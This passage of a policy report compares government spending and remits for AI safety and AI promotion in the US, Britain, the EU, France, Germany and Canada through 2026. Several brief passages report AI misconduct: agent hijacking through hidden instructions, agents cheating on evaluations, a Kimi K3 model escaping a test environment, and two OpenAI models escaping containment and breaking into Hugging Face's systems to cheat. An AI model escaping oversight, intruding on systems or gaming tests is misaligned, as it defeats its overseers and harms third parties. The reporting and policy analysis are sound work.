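Larger sums came through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems. It also gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, to speed up national security work with AI. Both sums pay for using AI, so they count as promotion even though part of the money serves defense.

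In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which is to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories, data and AI models in one system and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The House Science Committee presents the $265 million from the July law as part of the mission's background, but Congress granted that money more than four months before the mission existed. The sum is about 24 times CAISI's yearly base of $11 million, but it was a one-time grant, so the ratio exaggerates the yearly difference.

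The gap also predates Trump. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, but its 2025 budget request, which Congress never enacted, included $455 million for AI, cybersecurity and resilience in the energy sector, according to IAPS. That was nearly ten times the $47.7 million it sought for AI research and testing at NIST, though not all of the $455 million was for AI.

Federal funding to promote AI grew at some agencies after 2025 but not at others. The Energy Department gained money for AI, but the 2027 budget request would give the National Science Foundation less for AI research than the foundation had planned to spend in 2025. The same request would more than double the evaluation center's budget.

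## Did the safety institutes' work change when their names did?

The British and American AI safety institutes kept testing models for chemical, biological and cyber risks after their governments renamed them in 2025. Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit but started a fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The American institute changed more. It took on the job of helping American AI companies compete, and the evaluations it has published since deal mainly with Chinese models.

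Kraus cites both renamings as evidence of a retreat from safety. The timing seems to support this, since Britain announced its new name on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended.

### The old and new remits

The British institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that the institute's early evaluations were likely to cover: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The work on society included bias, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy, and the work on loss of control covered models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that the renamed institute would work on "serious AI risks with security implications" and would not focus on bias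 or freedom of speech.

The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The old institute had focused on understanding AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research.

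An international network of such institutes changed its name in December 2025. The table compares the three.

| Body | Left | Stayed | Came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | Bias and discrimination | Chemical, biological and cyber risks, loss of control | A team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | General aim of reducing AI risks | Chemical, biological and cyber risks, voluntary agreements with developers | Assessing Chinese and other foreign models, tracking competition, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |
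| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | "Safety" in the name | All ten members, shared research on testing | Britain as coordinator |

Freedom of speech was never one of the British institute's four areas, so the institute could not have dropped it when its name changed. The closest subjects were disinformation and effects on democracy.

The American remit is for CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention loss of control, but "such as" leaves room for other risks. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which did cover loss of control, also stayed in force for another year.

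Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by standards that officials had imposed "under the guise of national security". But developers had cooperated with the old institute voluntarily, so renaming it did not remove any legal duty.

A new name can also bring little change in an institute's remit. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states the remit in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government had adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI.

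### Research on loss of control in Britain

After its name changed, the British institute continued to study systems that misbehave even when no criminal or hostile state is involved, which security in the ordinary sense would not cover. In his letter explaining the new name, Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Five months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. This includes work on systems that keep following human goals as they become more capable and that stay open to human oversight. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that badly aligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*,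 the project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to cloud computing, and private investors can back companies working on alignment.

The government said the fund was worth over £15 million. Its backers include a Canadian institute, charitable funders, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so British public spending did not rise by the full amount. Still, the government is unlikely to have let its institute lead an international fund on loss of control if it wanted the institute to drop the subject.

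The AI Security Institute's 2026 list of research areas is also close to the original plan. The examples given are cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Its work on autonomy covers whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them, much as proposed in the 2023 paper. Human influence and societal resilience continue part of the old work on society, but bias and discrimination are not on the list. The list doesn't include staff numbers, so loss of control may have gained or lost staff relative to crime and cyberattacks.

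The institute also kept publishing results on American models. In 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack against a company's network, a 32-stage exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack without help in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. It also took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The institute estimated that a human expert might need 12 hours.

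Kyle had told the AI Security Institute to test models wherever they came from. The institute continued to test American models and added Chinese ones, publishing cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026.

In a statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is mostly right, since the 2023 paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope and listed misuse by criminals and others as the first evaluation area. But "always" goes too far, because effects on society were also one of the four planned areas. Kyle's narrower claim, that the institute's work did not "centre on" bias, is easier to defend.

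### What the American center tests and publishes

Before the renaming, the American institute's best-known evaluations were of American models. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and its first joint evaluation with Britain was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The evaluations NIST has listed since June 2025 are of Chinese models, with American models for comparison. The table lists the main examples.

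| Date | Model | What CAISI examined |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Capability, security flaws, repetition of Chinese government narratives |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science and mathematics |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability compared with American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, cyber and biological safeguards, resistance to attack |
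| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the British institute | Cyber capability and safeguards |

These reports serve both competition and safety. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It also found that the model would help develop code for cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, so the public has good reason to want these results.

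CAISI still tests American models, but the public sees little of that work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) describes agreements that give CAISI access to frontier developers' models before and after release. Developers also waive their terms of service so testers can try to break the safeguards. CAISI reports the results to the companies confidentially.

The same presentation lists five focus areas for CAISI: helping the American economy adopt AI, shaping the international environment in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. CAISI's work seems less centered on trade promotion than this list suggests. Its tests cover dual-use abilities, meaning those with both harmless and harmful uses, in cyber, chemistry and biology. CAISI also chairs a task force of agencies, including the NSA and the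 Energy Department, that works on national security risks from AI.

Some projects continued after the name change but took on a competitive purpose. In January 2025, the institute published early experiments on agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent act against its user. CAISI later built a system that automatically searches for successful attacks, which it now uses partly to compare how vulnerable American and Chinese models are. CAISI has also studied how agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores. This matters for loss of control because a model that cheats on a test may also look safer than it is.

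Another project continued through both American renamings. In February 2025, the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the first result came out in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the benchmark consists of 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they mostly answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

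### Loss of independence in 2026

The changes that most weakened the American center came about a year after "safety" was dropped from its name. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

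By November, officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

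CAISI needed more influence. Transformer reports that it apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government forced the company to withdraw them in June, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. In safety documents for their new models that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

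Reports disagree about whether CAISI stopped publishing. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House that month to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its reports on Chinese models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. ABC News wrote in the same November article that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

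Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July, after the June restriction, and NIST also lists work on GLM-5.3, a model released in August. Its list includes guidance on handling incidents during model training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone. The restriction may have been brief, or it may have covered only some results.

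CAISI does seem to have dropped one subject, propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that it no longer published findings on this. America's AI Action Plan had recommended such evaluations. If Khanna is right, CAISI dropped work that the Trump administration had added, which fits a loss of independence better than a simple turn from safety to competition.

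Some members of Congress wanted to protect the center. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the center without Congress.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to their mission statement (2024). They chose research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities (ANSA, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut*, 2024).

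In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a closer focus on the science of testing. The American government's dislike of the word "safety" could also have played a part, though the announcement doesn't mention it.

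The network's new name describes methods instead of a purpose, and testing methods can be used to promote AI as well as to make it safer. The network nevertheless continued to meet. After a meeting in Seoul, it published a document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

British and American testers also kept working together. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested American companies' models before release. Kimi K3 was already available when they tested it,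 though its weights were not yet public.

The assessment measured what Kimi K3 could do when testers told it to attack. According to Khanna's letter, the model escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. An institute whose remit concentrates on cyber skills could miss this kind of behavior, although such escapes have also made loss of control a "demonstrable" risk.

### Who looks after the harms that left?

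Critics of the renamings object that a narrower remit leaves no public body responsible for some harms. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the British change as a move from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting crime and security threats. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page complained that safety also includes transparency, bias and responsible use. Carvao (2025) sees the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness, but MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* calls it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission".

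Neither government abandoned the subject of bias completely. Kyle answered that other parts of the department dealt with it, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. In the United States, a different NIST laboratory runs a program that helps organizations assess the good and bad effects of AI systems.

But these programs don't fully replace tests of frontier models. Suppose ten companies sell recruitment software based on the same model, and the model rates women's applications lower than men's. A regulator that oversees AI at the point of use might catch one of the companies. An institute that tested the model could have found the fault before any of them sold a product. Neither government has named a body to do this testing.

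There is a reasonable argument for the narrower British remit. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that only governments can run some national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. University researchers can test a model for bias without knowing how to build a weapon, so an institute with limited staff may do more good by focusing on work outsiders can't do. That would justify dropping bias from the remit only if another body took it over.

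Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor, a criticism that applies to the institutes' old names as much as their new ones. In the nuclear industry, engineers measured the risks, and elected representatives and regulators decided how much risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West write that nobody has made that decision for AI, and that talk of an arms race with China has helped the industry set its own limits. The British institute was never responsible for setting such limits. The 2023 paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left decisions about release to others, so the institute had no power to stop a dangerous model even before it was renamed.

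## Did the European Union trade safety for competitiveness?

The EU weakened its AI law in 2026, but mostly in the part that covers everyday uses of AI. It postponed by up to 16 months the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring. The duties for developers of the most capable models stayed in place, and the EU began to enforce them in August 2026. The EU also spends much more on promoting AI than on safety, though its spending on promotion is far less than the €200 billion it advertised in Paris.

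Strategies are a poor guide to the EU's position on safety because its main safety commitment is a law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act binds companies even if the European Commission, the EU's executive, leaves safety out of its strategies. But the Commission could keep praising safety while postponing companies' duties under the Act or employing too few people to enforce them. A retreat would therefore show in the Act's deadlines and in the staff and money for enforcement.

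The Act also makes the EU's safety budget look small, because it requires developers to test their own models and pay for the tests, and public budgets don't include that spending.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Union's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarizes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says an exemption for purely internal use does not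 cover models with systemic risk. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

These harms include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The list is wider than the remit of either renamed institute because it covers both loss of control and fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination.

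Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The danger from these systems comes more from their use than from the model, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it could not help anyone build a weapon.

### Four promotion plans

The EU set up its support for the AI industry and its safety regulator together. On 24 January 2024, six months before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission launched a package for start-ups and small companies, according to Europalov's *EUs handlingsplan for kunstig intelligens i Europa*. The package opened public supercomputers to AI companies through centers called AI Factories, and it supported generative AI projects, training and investment in start-ups. On the same day, the Commission decided to create the AI Office, which now enforces the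 Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Three larger announcements followed in 2025:

| Plan | Main money | What it contains on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation package, January 2024 | Support for generative AI from existing research and digital programs | No testing or safety research among the main measures, but the AI Office dates from the same day |
| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion, mostly private | A general aim of "trustworthy AI" |
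| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | €10 billion for supercomputers and AI Factories, close to €700 million for generative AI | Help with following the AI Act and a search for ways to simplify it |
| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | About €1 billion for the use of AI in industry and public services | Guidelines on the AI Act and research on safe frontier AI |

Only two of the 32 key actions in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) concern the AI Act. One is a help desk for companies, and the other is a process to find out which rules cause them trouble. Neither funds testing of models for dangerous abilities. The proportion is similar in Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

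In the plan, the Commission also predicted that the next frontier models would move towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across many tasks. In response, it planned to build "gigafactories", computing centers with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. It treated safety as something the AI Act already provided and called it "a selling point for European providers". It also wanted experience with the Act before considering any new AI legislation.

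Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan* describes the EU plan of the same name as a strategic shift towards industrial competitiveness alongside regulation. The plan is better described as an expansion, since the AI Factories and the generative AI program came from the 2024 package. Its newer element was the interest in simplifying the AI Act, which was less than a year old.

The October strategy contains more on safety. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI when they look for solutions to their problems. But it also promises basic research on AI, "in particular safe and secure frontier AI", through a new body called RAISE that pools money, computing power and researchers. The strategy gives no funding figure for this research. RAISE is also supposed to advance AI's capabilities,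 so its future budget will be hard to divide between safety and promotion.

### How much of the €200 billion is public?

At most a quarter of the €200 billion would come from public funds. In Paris, Commission President von der Leyen welcomed a private pledge of €150 billion and said that the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). The pledge came from an initiative of more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that international investors had "earmarked" the money for AI opportunities in Europe over five years. This does not commit them to any particular project, and they might have made some of these investments without the initiative.

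At least the first part of the €50 billion "top up" was money that the EU already had. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the initial funding would come from existing EU programs: Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU. Member states could add money from their regional development funds.

The announcement included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. To attract other investors, the EU budget would absorb part of any losses, though a public guarantee might cost nothing if a gigafactory did well. The €20 billion is therefore the investment the Commission hopes to bring about, and public spending could be much lower.

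The firmest figure is the €10 billion for AI Factories, which von der Leyen called the largest public investment in AI in the world. "This is not a promise – it is happening right now," she said. But according to the Action Plan, the total also covers supercomputing, includes contributions from member states, and spans 2021 to 2027. That averages about €1.4 billion a year, and the period began before ChatGPT's release.

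InvestAI could crowd out safety spending because it draws on existing programs. One of them, Digital Europe, also pays for the AI Office's evaluation contracts, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Any money the program spends on gigafactories is unavailable for testing. However, there is no sign that the Commission cut the contracts for this reason, and it opened the tender for them five months after it announced InvestAI.

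### The AI Office's staff and contracts

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so about half of its staff worked mainly on other things. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good". The office encourages companies to build and use AI as well as enforcing the rules they must follow, so its total staff is a poor measure of the EU's commitment to safety.

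The EU team that must examine the most capable models is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people, and Chloé Touzet of the French organization SaferAI told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 EU budget to handle the new enforcement tasks. This would be a large increase, but it still has to get through the budget procedure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even the entire safety and regulation teams plus all the new posts would total 110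 people.

The office also buys outside expertise. In July 2025, it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one type of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

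Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office on each group of risks to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes unacceptable. They then develop tests that only the Commission can see, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. They also adapt existing public tests and write a standard procedure for assessing a model's risks. On request, they carry out red-teaming and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous compared with other sources of help.

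The first lot went to a group led by the American nonprofit FAR.AI, which will work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, Touzet's organization. SaferAI is therefore both a contractor of the AI Office and one of the groups pressing it to enforce the law actively. A larger enforcement effort could bring SaferAI more work, though that doesn't make Touzet's criticism of the office's staffing wrong.

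Everything in the tender counts as safety under the strictest definition, and the tender covers loss of control. But if every contract lasts three years, the EU will pay only about €3 million a year. The €700 million for generative AI is 77 times the whole tender, although the two sums cover different periods and the tender excludes the salaries of the office's safety staff.

### The liability law and the delay

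The Commission announced the withdrawal of its AI Liability Directive in February 2025, the same week as the Paris summit. It had proposed the law in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. Without these rules, a victim may have to prove what went wrong inside a system that its own developers don't fully understand.

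Kraus counts the withdrawal among the signs of a retreat from safety, and the timing suggests that the new focus on competitiveness played a part. The Commission said it saw no prospect of an agreement between the member states and the European Parliament, which is believable because the proposal had made little progress for more than two years. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 8 December 2026. It covers injuries and damaged property, but it would not help someone denied a job by a biased hiring program. The withdrawal was a loss for safety, although the proposed protection had never been in force.

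The larger change began on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament and member states agreed on a text in May 2026. The final version, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
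|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

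The negotiators justified the delay by pointing out that the necessary standards and support measures were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Standards turn a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into specific tests. Without them, a small company might pay for the wrong tests and still break the law. Many governments were also late. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

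The amendment also simplifies the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, a change that has no end date and that late standards can't explain. The Commission had begun looking for such simplifications in April 2025, in a plan to make Europe a leader in AI. It's reasonable to conclude that competitiveness influenced the amendment, even if the standards problem was real.

The final text is firmer than the Commission's proposal in one respect. It sets fixed dates instead of tying the delay to the readiness of the standards, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association. The amendment also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and lets companies process certain personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The data provision could make some systems fairer, because a company often can't tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently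 unless it knows who belongs to which group.

The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under another law after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators were therefore willing to add a prohibition to a law they were otherwise making easier for companies to follow.

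People assessed by high-risk AI systems lose the most from the delay. A supplier of software that ranks job applicants now has until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, 16 months longer than planned. Older laws against discrimination still apply, but they mostly help people after they have been harmed. But the amendment hardly paused regulation for developers of frontier models, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a general pause in AI regulation.

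### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. It can demand documents and obtain access to models to evaluate them. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States and Britain, developers' cooperation with testing is still formally voluntary.

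An incident in July showed why these powers might matter. During a test, two OpenAI models escaped from their closed environment and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about this from a company's blog post. The Act's duty to report serious incidents had been in force for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

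The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies in the EU. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then and read the requests as the end of a grace period. The requests are still only the first step. Asking for documents takes little work, but testing a reluctant company's model would take up much of a 38-person team's time.

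Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a common way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with dangerous models, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

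Competition with the United States could still weaken enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most developers of the models in question are American. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to von der Leyen before August because they feared the Commission would hesitate to use its new powers. Such hesitation would not show up in any strategy or budget, because the duties and staff would stay the same even if the Commission imposed no fines.

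### France and Germany

Worries about competition were already strong in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, when governments were supposedly most concerned about safety. That month, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by proposing that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany also had a promising developer, Aleph Alpha. The EU still adopted binding duties for developers of these models.

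France's later plans mostly promoted AI but also addressed safety. In March 2024, a government-appointed commission made 25 recommendations and called for about €5 billion a year over five years, mainly to strengthen French research, skills, computing and companies. It also proposed a world organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems. The €5 billion a year was an expert proposal, not a budget request or an appropriation.

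President Emmanuel Macron announced a much larger sum, €109 billion, just before the Paris summit. It was overwhelmingly private and foreign investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data center campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. French safety spending would be a tiny share of this figure, but that share would be a poor measure of the French state's priorities.

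Ten days before the summit, France also founded INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI and its security. It brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that studies digital platforms. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so its costs are spread over its members' budgets. This makes France's spending on evaluation easy to miss, because there is no single budget line like the one for Britain's institute. INESIA may well have brought little new money, but France created it in the same weeks that it prepared its largest promotion campaign, which weakens the claim that promotion displaced evaluation.

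Germany had less of a safety agenda to abandon. The research ministry's AI action plan of November 2023 promised more than €1.6 billion over the parliamentary term and focused mainly on research, computing power, skills and the transfer of ideas to companies. The High-Tech Agenda, which a new government adopted in July 2025, names AI as one of six key technologies and aims for AI to generate a tenth of German economic output by 2030. It is more openly about economic growth than the action plan, but it also covers fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, while the action plan dealt only with AI. A drop in the number of pages on AI risks would partly reflect this wider scope.

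Germany also relies on the EU for much of its policy on frontier models. It takes part in the international network of AI institutes only through the EU, whereas France is a member in its own right. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in all member states, so a German government that wanted weaker rules for its developers would need the EU to change the law.

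## What did Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India fund?

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India set up AI safety institutes between February 2024 and January 2025, while expanding public support for AI. Australia announced one in November 2025. Where governments published separate amounts for safety funding, these were small from the start. Plans for binding rules were less successful than the institutes. A Canadian bill lapsed, Australia shelved its proposal, and Japan passed an AI law without penalties. Only South Korea combined an institute with a general AI law that allows fines on companies.

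### Canada

Canada funded its safety institute from a package meant to keep the country competitive in AI. On 7 April 2024, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced C$2.4 billion "to secure Canada's AI advantage". His office argued that other countries were investing heavily, especially in computing, and that Canada had to "raise the bar". A breakdown by ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, lists C$2 billion for computing, C$200 million for start-ups and AI adoption through regional agencies, and C$100 million to help smaller businesses build and use AI. It also lists C$50 million for workers whom AI might affect and C$50 million for the safety institute.

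The package also included C$5.1 million for an AI and Data Commissioner, according to the technology news site BetaKit. The commissioner was to enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Trudeau suspended Parliament. As in Britain, the government kept its institute but did not get a law imposing duties on companies.

Canada's AI safety institute opened in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of the risks the institute would address. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) also mentions systems that may "hinder human oversight" in its description of the institute's remit, so the remit covers loss of control as well as misuse.

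The Canadian institute's budget is C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. According to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, by late 2025 the institute had used this money to start 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous AI agents and ways of evaluating models. It had also funded ten smaller, riskier projects and two longer collaborations through the research organization CIFAR. One collaboration deals with fake evidence in the courts. The other, on models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects, took up a question of bias in the same year that Britain's institute dropped the subject.

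The institute also agreed to a C$1 million partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute for alignment research, and to cooperate with Cohere, Canada's main developer of large language models. According to the briefing, the Paris summit put more emphasis on adoption and innovation, but Canada and its closest allies still saw trust in AI as important.

#### A billion dollars that was mostly old money

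Canada's 2025 budget, the first under Prime Minister Mark Carney, provided C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. According to the technology site MobileSyrup, C$800 million of this came from money already set aside in 2024, so only C$125.6 million was new.

The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, calculates in *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* that almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding was not new. The funding includes C$25 million that Statistics Canada was to redirect from its existing budget to measure AI use. The Dais also notes that the government announced no new AI programs while it waited for the results of a consultation on its next strategy.

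The 2024 and 2025 budgets together provided about C$2.1 billion for computing. In an exchange recorded by the Senate of Canada, a senator described the 2025 money as "another $1 billion" on top of the C$2 billion from 2024. That would make C$3 billion, but it counts most of the 2025 money twice. Comparing this larger total with the institute's unchanged C$50 million would greatly overstate the growth in spending on promotion.

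#### The 2026 strategy

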